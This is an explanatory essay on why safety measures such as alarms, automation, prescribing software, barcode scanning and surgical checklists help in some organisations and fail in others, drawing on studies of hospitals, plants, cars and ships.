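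The categories are hard to measure. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred an industry's complexity and coupling from a rough idea of how often it had system accidents. If so, the chart's explanation of those accidents is partly circular. He thought a proper test would need stricter definitions and systems he had not already examined. Leveson and her co-workers would classify individual designs instead of whole industries, because two plants in the same industry can differ greatly. They also argue that comparisons make sense only between systems with similar hazards. A bakery with complicated machinery is still less dangerous than a refinery, because it contains nothing that could poison a town.

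Near misses are also ambiguous evidence. Sagan collected many frightening ones from the history of American nuclear weapons, and they could be evidence of luck or of strong defences. He concluded, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, that the military had done worse than people knew but better than they should have expected.

### When another layer is worth having

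A protection that causes some accidents may still prevent more than it causes. Brooker (2019), a software engineer, says the complexity added by a backup in a computer system must not reduce availability, or working time, by more than the backup increases it. He also says the system must reliably detect which of its redundant parts are healthy, which would address the hidden decay that worried Rasmussen.

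The arithmetic of layers shows why an extra protection can be worthwhile in one place and harmful in another. Suppose tanks across an industry come close to overflowing 1,000 times a year, a tenth of each protection's failures share a cause, and every protection added to the tanks causes one accident a year of its own:

| Protection added | Overflows before | Overflows after | Net accidents avoided |
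|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 100 | 18.1 | 80.9 |
| Third | 18.1 | 10.7 | 6.4 |
| Fourth | 10.7 | 10.1 | −0.3 |

The fourth protection is as well made as the others and causes no more accidents than they do, but it does net harm because the earlier ones leave so few accidents for it to prevent. An industry with many layers of protection should therefore be more suspicious of a new one than an industry with few.

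These figures are invented, and real organisations seldom know how many accidents a protection causes. They can instead compare total harm with and without the protection, since the total includes any accidents it causes. Electronic stability control could in principle cause a crash by braking a wheel at the wrong moment, but fatal single-vehicle crashes fell sharply even with any such crashes counted.

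## What do alarms and automation do to the people who supervise them?

Many protections, such as smoke alarms and the care home's door alarm, work only if somebody responds to them. The care home's staff had alarm fatigue, which means that people respond more slowly or stop responding after hearing many alarms that are false or need no action. Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when emergencies are rare, so the slow response was not simply the staff's fault.

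### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a hospital monitor repeatedly checks a patient's heart, and one check in 1,000 coincides with a real emergency. The monitor detects 95% of emergencies and gives a false alarm on 5% of the other checks. In 100,000 checks there are 100 emergencies, of which it detects 95. The other 99,900 checks produce 4,995 false alarms:

95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 0.019

Only about 1 alarm in 54 is real because emergencies have a low base rate, meaning that few checks coincide with one. If one check in ten did, about two thirds of the same monitor's alarms would be real. Alarms therefore become less believable as a hospital gets safer. If better treatment halved the number of emergencies, only about 1 alarm in 106 would be real.

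A hospital that worries about missing an emergency can lower the monitor's threshold, so that it takes less to set off an alarm. These are plausible results for one monitor at three settings, again for 100,000 checks and 100 emergencies:

| Setting | Emergencies detected | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 90 | 1,998 | 1 in 23 |
| Middle threshold | 95 | 4,995 | 1 in 54 |
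| Low threshold | 99 | 16,983 | 1 in 173 |

Lowering the threshold from middle to low detects four more emergencies and adds about 3,000 false alarms for each one. If nurses answer 90% of alarms at the middle setting, they reach about 86 of the 100 emergencies. At the low setting, they would have to answer at least 86% of alarms to reach as many. If the extra false alarms push their response rate below that, the more sensitive monitor leaves more emergencies unanswered.

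Reducing false alarms without missing more emergencies requires better information. Suppose the monitor, at its middle setting, also checks blood pressure before it sounds, and this check confirms 95% of real alarms and only 5% of false ones. About 90 real alarms and 250 false ones would remain, so more than one in four would be real. This assumes that errors in the two signals are independent, which they may not be, since a patient's movement can disturb several sensors at once.

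### What intensive care nurses hear

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units at a San Francisco hospital in March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients that month, and their monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day. At that rate, a nurse with two patients would hear 187 alarms in a twelve-hour shift. Checking each one for a minute would take more than three hours.

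Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false. A single patient accounted for 45% of the sample, so the exact figure depends heavily on that patient. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites earlier estimates of 86 to 99.5%.

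Many of the true alarms did not call for treatment either. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast heart rhythm that can kill, but guidelines recommend treating it in hospital only if it lasts 30 seconds or causes symptoms. Drew and her co-workers excluded one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of the other 168 true alarms lasted that long, so a nurse who ignored these alarms would usually have been right. But all 12 were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died.

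Some of the alarms were avoidable. One patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the hospital's standard alarm limit was 130. Nobody adjusted the settings, and the monitor produced 211 alarms an hour over a six-day stay. Ordinary movements such as brushing one's teeth could look like a dangerous heart rhythm on the monitor. In 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart, at least one of the seven available recordings of the heart's electrical activity showed a heartbeat, so software that used all seven could have prevented most of these alarms.

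A short delay before an alarm sounds also helps. If the monitors had waited for ten seconds of ventricular tachycardia, they would have given 85% fewer true alarms for it. A 30-second wait would have been too long, because every episode that lasted 30 seconds was a cardiac arrest.

The study counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded or whether patients came to harm. The evidence that alarm fatigue kills comes mostly from individual cases. In one case, which the American press reported widely in 2010, a patient died after several low-heart-rate alarms that no staff recalled hearing. Federal investigators named alarm fatigue as a contributing cause. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a research review, links excessive alarms to more stress and less trust in the alarm systems.

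### Do patients do better with fewer alarms?

*Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* reviews nine studies of attempts to improve alarms in intensive care. Most reported fewer alarms or less staff fatigue, but they rarely measured what happened to patients. The number of alarms is a surrogate measure of patient safety, and a hospital can easily reduce it without making patients safer, for example by switching off the monitors.

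The evidence about harm is better for a simpler device, the pressure pad that sounds an alarm when a frail patient gets up from a bed or chair. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial on 18 wards in Melbourne. All the wards began with their usual alarms. The researchers randomly assigned when each ward would change and whether it would use fewer alarms or try to stop using them. They measured the number of falls as the main outcome and also counted injuries from falls.

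Hospital managers and clinicians had agreed beforehand that giving up the alarms would be acceptable if it caused fewer than 2 extra falls per 1,000 days of bed use. Wards that cut back had an estimated 0.22 more falls, with an upper confidence limit just under 2, so cutting back narrowly met that standard. Wards told to stop had an estimated 0.90 more, with an upper limit of 3.68, so it remains unclear whether stopping meets it. Injuries did not differ significantly in either group, and patients on the wards told to stop reported less sleep disturbance from alarms.

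The agreed limit allowed falls to rise by a fifth from the usual rate of about 10 per 1,000 bed days, so a more cautious hospital might not find the result reassuring. Many wards also did not always follow their instructions. Those told to stop using alarms had done so in only 29 of 45 monthly counts.

*Systematic Review and Meta-Analyses of Mobilization Alarms for Prevention of Falls* (Haines, Stephen and colleagues, 2026) combined this kind of evidence from many hospitals. In randomised trials, wards with alarms had 0.93 times as many falls as wards without (95% bounds 0.83 to 1.04) and the same number of injuries from falls (1.00, 0.87 to 1.16). The alarms looked effective when non-randomised studies were added, but there were signs that unfavourable results from those studies had gone unpublished, and some seemed to have stopped collecting data just after unusually good months. Haines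 and Pu worked on both the trial and this review, so the two are not fully independent.

Alarm fatigue may not be the main reason bed alarms fail. Pu and co-workers cite an observational study in which 52% of activations were false, a much smaller share than in intensive care. In the same study, nurses who were not already in the room took 65 seconds on average to respond, and a patient can fall in much less time than that. Staff can still treat a cardiac arrest after it has begun, so the results for bed alarms are a poor guide to what would happen if a hospital stopped using heart monitors.

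### Bainbridge's ironies

One response to unreliable human attention is to automate the work itself and keep a person on hand for emergencies. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this gives the person a job few people could do well. She was a psychologist at University College London who wrote mainly about plants that run continuous processes, such as chemical works. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

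1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, so the easy cases go and the hard ones stay.
2. The operator now takes over mainly when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal running.
3. He has less skill than before, because the automation does the work that used to keep him in practice.
4. Between emergencies he has to watch for rare failures, which people do badly.

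Even simple skills can fade without practice. A skilled operator moving a process to a new level makes a few adjustments and it settles quickly, while a beginner overshoots, corrects, and overshoots again. After a long period of watching an automated plant, the skilled operator may perform like the beginner. He may also be unable to tell whether a gauge is swinging because of a fault or because of his own clumsy correction.

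An operator called in by an alarm lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran a process by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone responding to an alarm has to act without that preparation.

Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could concentrate for no more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm helps, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it becomes too large to correct.

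Her last irony is that the most reliable automation may require the most spending on training, because its operators get almost no practice on the job. Plants in her day could rely on operators who had learned to run them by hand, but later operators would not have that experience. The same worry now extends to doctors who use diagnostic software.

Automation may still make a plant safer, depending on which disturbances cause its accidents. Suppose operators deal with 100 disturbances a year, 95 routine and five difficult, and one of the 100 leads to an accident. Automation then handles all the routine ones perfectly. If every disturbance was equally likely to cause the accident, the plant now averages one accident every 20 years, and the operators' failure rate would have to rise 20-fold to cancel that gain. But if the accidents always came from difficult disturbances, automation has prevented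 none of them, and any loss of skill adds more. Bainbridge gives no accident rates that would show which case is more common.

She recommends automatic shutdown where stopping a process is simple and cheap, though this is no use for an aircraft in flight. She also suggests that operators control the process by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce unforeseen faults, so for extreme situations she recommends teaching general strategies instead of specific responses.

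### Complacency and loss of skill

Bainbridge's argument involves two different problems, complacency and loss of skill. Complacency means checking a system less than its failures warrant because it has usually worked. Loss of skill means being less able to do the job by hand. A complacent pilot may fly well once he realises that the autopilot has failed, while a pilot who has lost the skill may notice the failure at once and still lose control.

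An airline could separate complacency from loss of skill in a simulator by telling some pilots that the autopilot has failed and leaving others to find out. If only the pilots who were told recover easily, the problem is noticing. If both groups struggle, the problem is more likely to be skill. The distinction matters because practice at flying by hand will not keep an expert alert in front of a quiet display, and a reminder to pay attention will not restore a skill. Both complacency and alarm fatigue end with somebody missing a real failure, but complacency comes from long experience of nothing going wrong and alarm fatigue from too many warnings.

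In *Human Machine Interaction Failure Modes in Maritime Grounding Accidents*, Kaci and Sharma (2026) analysed official reports on 30 ships that ran aground and found a pattern that looks like complacency. Over-reliance on automation tended to appear alongside a lone officer on watch, unused navigational information and a failure to make decisions, a combination they call "Passive Navigation". A second pattern combined overwork with late decisions and poor communication, which suggests that attentive crews ran aground too. Because the study covered only accidents, it cannot show how often lone officers relied on the same equipment and arrived safely.

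### Brakes that wait and cars that steer

Some car automation, such as automatic emergency braking, acts only when the car is about to hit something. Partial automation, by contrast, turns the driver into a supervisor. It steers, sets the speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead for long stretches, while the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over.

Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, studied both for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). She used police reports from 17 American states on Nissan Rogues from the 2017 to 2019 model years and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. She concentrated on motorways, where drivers mostly use partial automation, and on the kinds of crash it might prevent. "Lane departures" are cars that drift out of their lane, and many of the cars had a separate system that steers them back:

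| Cars and crashes | Comparison | Change in crash rate | 95% confidence bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end, motorways | Emergency braking against no system | −49% | −64% to −29% |
| Nissan, rear-end, motorways | Partial automation added to emergency braking | −26% | −45% to 0% |
| Nissan, rear-end, slow roads | Partial automation added to emergency braking | −43% | −59% to −20% |
| Nissan, lane departures, motorways | Partial automation added to lane departure prevention | −25% | −44% to 0% |
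| Nissan, lane departures, slow roads | Partial automation added to lane departure prevention | −31% | −49% to −7% |
| BMW, lane departures, motorways | Partial automation added to lane departure prevention | −11% | −32% to +17% |

Emergency braking roughly halved rear-end crashes. Partial automation also seemed to help the Nissans, but its estimated benefit was larger on roads with a limit of 35 miles an hour or less than on motorways. If the automation were preventing crashes, the benefit should have been smaller on the slower roads, where Nissan's system steers only if there is a vehicle ahead to follow and drivers seldom switch such systems on. Something else about the cars or their owners probably explains much of the apparent benefit.

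Better headlights may partly explain why Rogues with partial automation crashed less. IIHS (2024) reports that these cars were more likely to have good headlights, and that the gap in lane departures was widest in the dark. But headlights are a weaker explanation for the gap in rear-end crashes, because the car in front has its own lights. Perhaps more careful drivers bought the better-equipped cars.

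Cicchino did not know whether the automation was on when a car crashed. In a Volvo study she cites, drivers used a similar system for an average of only 8 to 20% of their motorway miles. If BMW drivers used theirs for a fifth of their miles, and it prevented half of their crashes while it was on, their total would fall by only 10%. The BMW result is compatible with either a benefit of that size or no benefit. The Nissan result is harder to believe, because a system that was on for a fifth of the miles could not cut crashes by 26% even if it prevented every crash while it was on.

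Insurance claims for the same makes show a similar pattern. The Highway Loss Data Institute, which works with IIHS, found that Nissans with emergency braking and a collision warning had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles, and BMWs with the same features had 13% fewer. BMWs that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer, though their emergency braking was better too. Partial automation brought no further significant reduction for either make.

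Bainbridge's argument is one possible explanation for the missing benefit. Cicchino cites studies in which drivers using partial automation looked away from the road more often and for longer, and did more things unrelated to driving. But her crash data cannot show that inattention cancelled a benefit, because emergency braking had already prevented many of the crashes that partial automation might have prevented, and the partial automation systems were early versions. In *Advanced driver assistance*, an IIHS overview that includes research from 2026, Mueller still treats the effect of partial automation on safety as unknown.

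Removing the supervisor avoids the problem if the machine is good enough. Mueller reports a 2026 IIHS comparison in which Waymo's driverless taxis had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The comparison covers only one company's fleet, which operates only in areas the company has chosen.

Most cars with automated steering still need the driver to supervise, so manufacturers add systems that sound an alert when the driver isn't paying attention. As with other alarms, drivers may learn to ignore these alerts if too many are false. The systems may also miss drivers who are watching the road but trust the automation too much. Mueller cites studies in which such people saw a hazard in front of them and still did not intervene. A camera that checks whether drivers are looking at the road would not have detected this problem.

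## Why does the same tool work in one organisation and not in another?

Two Dutch hospitals introduced the same prescribing software, running on the same computer. The university medical centre, whose computing department housed the computer, failed to get the software into use, while the regional hospital succeeded. OHSU's *CPOE Bibliography* (2019) summarises this comparison, which Aarts and Berg published in 2004. They studied how the introduction went, so their result does not show whether the software reduced harm to patients. But it counts against the predictability assumption, because nobody could have forecast the two different outcomes from the software's design alone.

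Prescribing software, which researchers call computerised physician order entry (CPOE), lets doctors type their orders for drugs, tests and treatments instead of writing them on paper. It removes illegible handwriting and can warn a doctor about a wrong dose. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, which pools earlier studies, found about half as many preventable drug injuries with software as with paper (risk ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.71). Most of the studies only compared a hospital before and after it bought the software. The analysis also left out children, whose doses depend on their weight and age. Three well-known studies of deaths come from children's hospitals, and their results differ.

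### Three children's hospitals

The Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh introduced its software across the whole hospital over six days in October 2002. In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) studied 1,942 children sent there by other hospitals for specialised care, to test whether the software had reduced deaths. In the 13 months before the change, 39 of 1,394 children died (2.80%). In the five months after it, 36 of 548 died (6.57%). After adjusting for other influences on mortality, they found that the odds of dying were 3.28 times as high with the software (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

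Seattle Children's Hospital made the same change in 2003. In *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation*, Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues (2006) examined 2,533 admissions to its intensive care unit in the 13 months before the change and the 13 months after. The death rate fell from 4.22% to 3.46%, a difference that could easily be chance. They also found no rise in the death rate in the first five months after the change.

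All the Pittsburgh children had come from other hospitals, but only 284 of the Seattle patients had. The death rate among those 284 fell from 9.6% to 6.29%, which implies 12 deaths before the change and 10 after. These numbers are too small to distinguish a modest benefit from a modest harm, but they make a rise in mortality as large as Pittsburgh's unlikely. The 95% interval for the odds ratio, unadjusted for how ill the children were, runs from about 0.26 to 1.5, entirely below Pittsburgh's interval.

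Lucile Packard Children's Hospital, at Stanford, switched to computerised order entry in the autumn of 2007. Christopher Longhurst and his colleagues reviewed nearly 100,000 discharges from January 2001 to April 2009. They found that the death rate fell by 20% after the switch, which they estimated as 36 fewer deaths in 18 months (Stanford Medicine, 2010). The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8% to 40%, so the true fall could be anywhere from almost nothing to twice the estimate.

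### What the hospitals did differently

All three hospitals bought their software from the same company, Cerner, so the choice of supplier cannot explain the results. Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013), an interview with Longhurst, describes how far Stanford adapted the product and how much it borrowed from hospitals that had gone first. The main differences were these:

| | Pittsburgh | Seattle | Stanford |
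|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths after the change | Rose | No significant change | Fell |
| Patients studied | Children sent from other hospitals | Intensive care patients | Patients across the hospital |
| Months before and after | 13 and 5 | 13 and 13 | 82 and 18 |
| Preparation | Standard version, installed in 6 days | Used lessons from earlier problems elsewhere | Heavily adapted version, 22 months after the project began |
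| Order sets | None that worked | Standardised | Already in use on paper |
| Urgent drugs | Only through the software | Separate route for emergencies | Reached patients about 20% faster |

An order set is a ready-made group of orders for a common condition, so the doctor doesn't have to enter each one. The Hospitalist's *Code Pink* (2006) summarises the problems caused by the lack of order sets in Pittsburgh, and several other delays that Han and colleagues described. Doctors could no longer order drugs for a child who was on the way to the hospital, because the child was not yet in the system. After a doctor entered an order, a nurse had to activate it and the pharmacy had to process it. This work kept doctors and nurses at computers and away from the bedside, and the screens sometimes seemed to freeze.

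Joseph Carcillo, one of the Pittsburgh researchers, gave more detail in *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006). An order that took seconds to write by hand could need 10 to 20 clicks. While the pharmacist was working on an order, the doctor could not add another, even if the child had suddenly got worse. Nurses who used to make up urgent drugs straight from a dispensing machine now had to wait for the computer.

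The hospital in Seattle avoided some of these problems. AHRQ PSNet's *Computerized provider order entry implementation*, a summary from the American government's patient safety website, reports that the hospital cut the time needed to enter orders, kept a way to get drugs without the software in emergencies, and urged doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. Stanford's managers tracked 32 measures of their project's progress, and included deaths because of what had happened in Pittsburgh.

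Hospitals buy prescribing software mainly to prevent drug errors, but drug errors did not reliably predict deaths at Stanford or Pittsburgh. Longhurst's team found no significant change in harm from drugs at Stanford, where deaths fell. At Pittsburgh, deaths rose among the transferred children, even though an earlier study had found significantly fewer drug injuries with the software. Longhurst suspects that speed mattered more, since urgent drugs, scans and laboratory results all came faster at Stanford after the change and probably slower at Pittsburgh.

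Nobody timed the Pittsburgh delays, which weakens this explanation. Gesteland, Nebeker and Gardner (2006), in *These Are the Technologies That Try Men's Souls*, call the evidence for the delays anecdotal, though they also think the hospital should have foreseen slower drug delivery. Doctors who have seen more children die will naturally look for a reason, and they will easily remember a frozen screen.

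### Why before-and-after studies cannot settle the cause

A before-and-after study mixes the effects of new software with those of anything else that changed at about the same time. Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006) make this objection to the Pittsburgh study in *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, because the hospital changed its procedures along with its software. For instance, managers decide whether urgent drugs must go through the computer, and they could drop such a rule without changing the software.

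Han and colleagues acknowledged that their design could not establish cause and effect. Their five months with the software ran from October to March, when children may be sicker, so they compared that period with the same months a year earlier. Deaths were still higher with the software. Longhurst says that the whole increase came in the first three months, and that Pittsburgh later reversed it. A study that began in the fourth month might have found no increase.

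Longhurst stressed that Stanford's result was a correlation, and that the hospital had also changed its intensive care staffing, started a training programme for new nurses and set up a rapid response team, which any ward can call when a child is deteriorating. Sharek, Parast and colleagues (2007), in *Effect of a rapid response team on hospital-wide mortality and code rates*, had already studied that team with the same kind of design and found that deaths fell by 18%, from 1.01 to 0.83 per 100 discharges, after it started work in September 2005.

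That earlier fall lies inside the "before" period of the software study, which covers 82 months. For the first 56 there was no rapid response team, and for the last 26 there was. If the death rate was 1.01 in the first stretch and 0.83 in the second, the average for the whole period is:

(56 × 1.01 + 26 × 0.83) / 82 ≈ 0.95

If the software then did nothing and the rate stayed at 0.83, a before-and-after study would still report a fall of 13%, more than half of the 20% that Longhurst's team found. The calculation is rough, because the two studies selected patients differently and made different adjustments, but it shows how a real improvement from one measure can be mistaken for a benefit of the next.

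These differences make it risky to rank the hospitals. Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, collected comments from seven specialists on the Pittsburgh and Seattle studies and concluded that the two were "almost non-comparable". They thought the outcome often depends more on the organisation than on the particular technology. That is a reasonable reading, but it is hard to prove because the studies are so difficult to compare.

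### A trial in one hospital

Researchers can get better evidence by introducing the software to wards in a random order, so that some wards use it while others still use paper. In *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2022) did this with eight groups of wards at an Australian children's hospital and checked 35,260 drug orders for mistakes.

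In the first 70 days with the software, the overall rate of prescribing errors hardly changed, but errors serious enough to cause harm rose by 62% (95% interval 28% to 104%). A year after the switch, total errors were 36% below the level on paper, while potentially harmful errors had only returned to about their original level. By then every ward had the software, so the one-year figures are another before-and-after comparison.

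The results help explain how a hospital that tracks outcomes for five months and one that tracks them for eighteen can reach opposite conclusions about similar software. In 122 short interviews, staff mostly blamed the early problems on inexperience, awkward screens and having to use paper and computer records side by side. Time cannot be the whole explanation, though, because deaths in Seattle did not rise even at the start.

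The trial also shows that error rates can be a poor measure of injury rates. Reviewers found 14 errors linked to harm among 9,635 paper orders and 26 among 16,734 computer orders, about 1.5 per 1,000 in both cases. With so few injuries, the trial could easily have missed a moderate change in harm.

### Errors that the software made easier

Some of the mistakes came from the way the software itself worked. The sociologist Ross Koppel and his co-workers spent two years studying a 750-bed American teaching hospital, where they interviewed staff, followed doctors and nurses at work and surveyed 261 junior doctors. Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005), in *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*, list 22 kinds of error risk that the software made easier. These are some of them:

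- The screen displayed the tablet sizes that the pharmacy stocked. If a normal dose was 20 or 30 milligrams but the pharmacy bought 10-milligram tablets, some doctors took 10 milligrams for the usual dose. In the survey, 73% had used the display within three months to find a low dose of an unfamiliar drug.
- Ordering a new dose did not cancel the old one. A doctor who forgot the second step could give the patient both.
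- A patient's drugs could be spread over as many as 20 screens.
- Antibiotic orders ran out after three days unless a doctor renewed them, but the reminder was a sticker on the paper chart, which doctors who ordered by computer seldom saw.
- Allergy warnings appeared only after the doctor had placed the order. Some doctors ignored them and relied on the pharmacist, a habit close to alarm fatigue.

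Most of these faults arise from how the software interacts with other parts of the hospital. Listing tablet sizes makes sense for a pharmacist who manages stock, and a paper sticker works well if doctors use paper charts, so testing the software alone would not have revealed either problem.

Supporters of the technology soon objected that the study covered a single hospital and a product dating from the late 1960s, which the hospital had since replaced (American Medical News, 2005). More fundamentally, Koppel and his co-workers counted the ways that errors could occur with the software and how often doctors noticed them, but not the paper errors that the software prevented, so their study cannot show whether patients were worse off.

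New errors also appear in more favourable conditions. Redwood, Rajakumar and colleagues (2011), in *Does the implementation of an electronic prescribing system create unintended medication errors?*, studied an English hospital whose own doctors and programmers had built its software together and introduced it gradually over several years. Of 485 drug incidents that staff reported in five months, 73 (15%) could not have happened without the software. Staff do not report most errors, so the true share could be higher or lower.

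### Barcodes on the wristband

A correct prescription can still go to the wrong patient. To prevent this, many hospitals have nurses scan barcodes on the drug and the patient's wristband, and a computer warns them if the two do not match the prescription. *Effect of Bar-Code Technology on the Safety of Medication Administration* (2010), by Eric Poon and colleagues, reports a test of such a system at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Observers watched nurses give 14,041 doses. Not counting timing errors, nurses made errors with 11.5% of doses on units without the system and 6.8% on units with it. Errors that could have harmed the patient fell by half, from 3.1% to 1.6%. The study did not measure injuries.

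*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), another study led by Koppel, looked at how nurses used barcode systems in five hospitals. It describes 15 kinds of workaround, or ways of doing the job that bypass part of a tool's intended use. Some nurses kept spare copies of patients' barcodes on a trolley, on a door frame or on their belts, and scanned those instead of the wristbands. A nurse who does this can scan the wrong copy and give the drug to the wrong patient, and the computer will still record a match.

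The team identified 31 causes, and few had much to do with laziness. Wristbands got wet, torn or chewed. Some drugs arrived without a barcode, batteries ran down, and the wireless connection failed in parts of the building. When a patient is in pain and the wristband won't scan, the nurse has to either break the scanning rule or delay treatment. Nurses overrode the system's warnings for about 10% of the drugs they recorded.

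The two studies are compatible because Poon's figures are averages for a working hospital. They already include the effects of whatever workarounds its nurses used, and more than half of the errors remained. The hospital had also invested in a pharmacy operation that put barcodes on single doses that lacked them. Scanning properly is much easier when every packet has a working barcode.

Workarounds can also protect patients. If a child's heart stops, a nurse who takes the drug first and records it later is doing the right thing. The Seattle hospital had planned a separate route for emergency drugs, in effect an official workaround that staff could use openly. Pittsburgh's doctors had no such route. Managers who ban every workaround may therefore remove a protection, but if they tolerate them all, they may never learn that the wristbands don't scan. It makes more sense to find out why staff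 use each one, then fix the cause or make the exception official.

### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist is a sheet of paper, yet it has had a similarly uneven record to software and scanners, so the complexity of those technologies is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The team in the operating theatre reads the checklist's 19 items aloud, some before the anaesthetic, some before the first cut and the rest before the patient leaves the room. For example, they confirm the patient's name and the site of the operation, and make sure that no sponges are missing.

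Alex Haynes and colleagues tested a surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle, London, Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009) compares 3,733 patients from before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 from after. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

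Hospitals across Ontario adopted surgical checklists. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), David Urbach and colleagues compared the three months before and after the change at 101 of these hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The adjusted death rate was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, which is not a significant difference, and the complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

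The Ontario study was large enough to detect an effect like the one Haynes found. About 780 of the 109,341 patients in the first period died (0.71%), so a halving of the death rate would have been unmistakable. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was 0.80 to 1.03, which rules out a halving but allows for a reduction of up to a fifth.

One explanation is that Ontario's surgical teams ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist calls for. Lucian Leape, a surgeon who helped to found the patient safety movement, argued in an editorial published with the study that the checklist probably failed because the teams had not really used it. The hospitals reported almost universal compliance, but self-reported figures can be unreliable. For *Implementing a Surgical Checklist* (2012), Shauna Levy and colleagues watched 142 operations at a children's hospital whose records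 showed 100% compliance. On average, the teams carried out 4 of the 13 checks due before the first cut, and no team carried out all of them.

Low baseline risk could also explain the result, because good hospitals may already have been doing most of the steps on the checklist. Haynes's data partly support this, since the death rate at the four hospitals in richer countries fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. The explanation fits complications less well, because they fell by nearly a third at those hospitals but not at all in Ontario. However, Haynes's team collected data specifically for their study, while Urbach relied on routine hospital records, which miss many complications.

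Both studies also share the weakness of Longhurst's, because neither had a comparison group of hospitals that went without the checklist over the same period. In Haynes's study, the staff knew that researchers were watching for complications, which alone may have made them more careful. Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) ran a stronger trial in Norway, randomly choosing the order in which surgical departments in two hospitals started using the checklist. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but this drop was not statistically significant.

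The Norwegian result is good evidence that a checklist can reduce complications when a hospital introduces it with care. It makes Leape's explanation more likely but doesn't confirm it, because nobody observed what the teams did in Ontario's operating theatres. Price and Lau (2014), in *The clinical adoption meta-model*, recommend following a new system through four stages: whether it is available, whether people use it, whether their work changes, and whether patients do better. They cite a trial of computerised treatment advice in 60 English general practices, which found no benefit for patients. The computers' logs showed that doctors had hardly opened the program, but Ontario had no equivalent logs for its checklist.

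### Safe on paper

A hospital that reports full compliance while its teams skip most of the checks has adopted the checklist only symbolically. Its records satisfy inspectors without making patients any safer. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive, for example when a nurse has to complete the form before the operation can start.

The accounting scholar Michael Power explained in *The Audit Society* (1997) why inspection encourages this. Auditors can rarely examine the work itself, because there is too much of it and it is often finished before they arrive. They instead examine the organisation's system for controlling the work, which in practice means reading its documents. Organisations learn what auditors look for and arrange their activities to produce it. Ontario required hospitals to publish their checklist compliance, which gave them a stronger reason to get the form filled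 in than to find out whether the surgeon had stopped to listen.

In *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019), Drew Rae and David Provan define safety work as everything people do in the name of safety, such as meetings, training, audits and risk assessments. The safety of work is how well protected people are while they do their jobs. An organisation can double its safety work without protecting people any better. Rae and Provan accept that some of the extra activity meets other needs, such as showing a regulator or a customer that the company takes its duties seriously, but there is a danger that managers will count it as protection.

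*Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) discusses safety activities that give people more confidence than the knowledge they produce justifies. Suppose one chemical plant in ten has a serious hidden fault. A method of analysis that finds half of these faults and raises no false alarms would pass 95 plants in 100, five of them faulty, so a pass lowers the chance of a fault from one in ten to one in 19. A method that cannot find the fault would pass all 100, and the chance would stay at one in ten. The owner of a plant that passes gets the same certificate in both cases and is probably equally reassured.

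In September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Over the previous few years, its manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod, a written argument that the aircraft was acceptably safe. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger, which came from fuel leaking near very hot pipes. The people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had been flying for more than thirty years, and they wrote the case to document that assumption.

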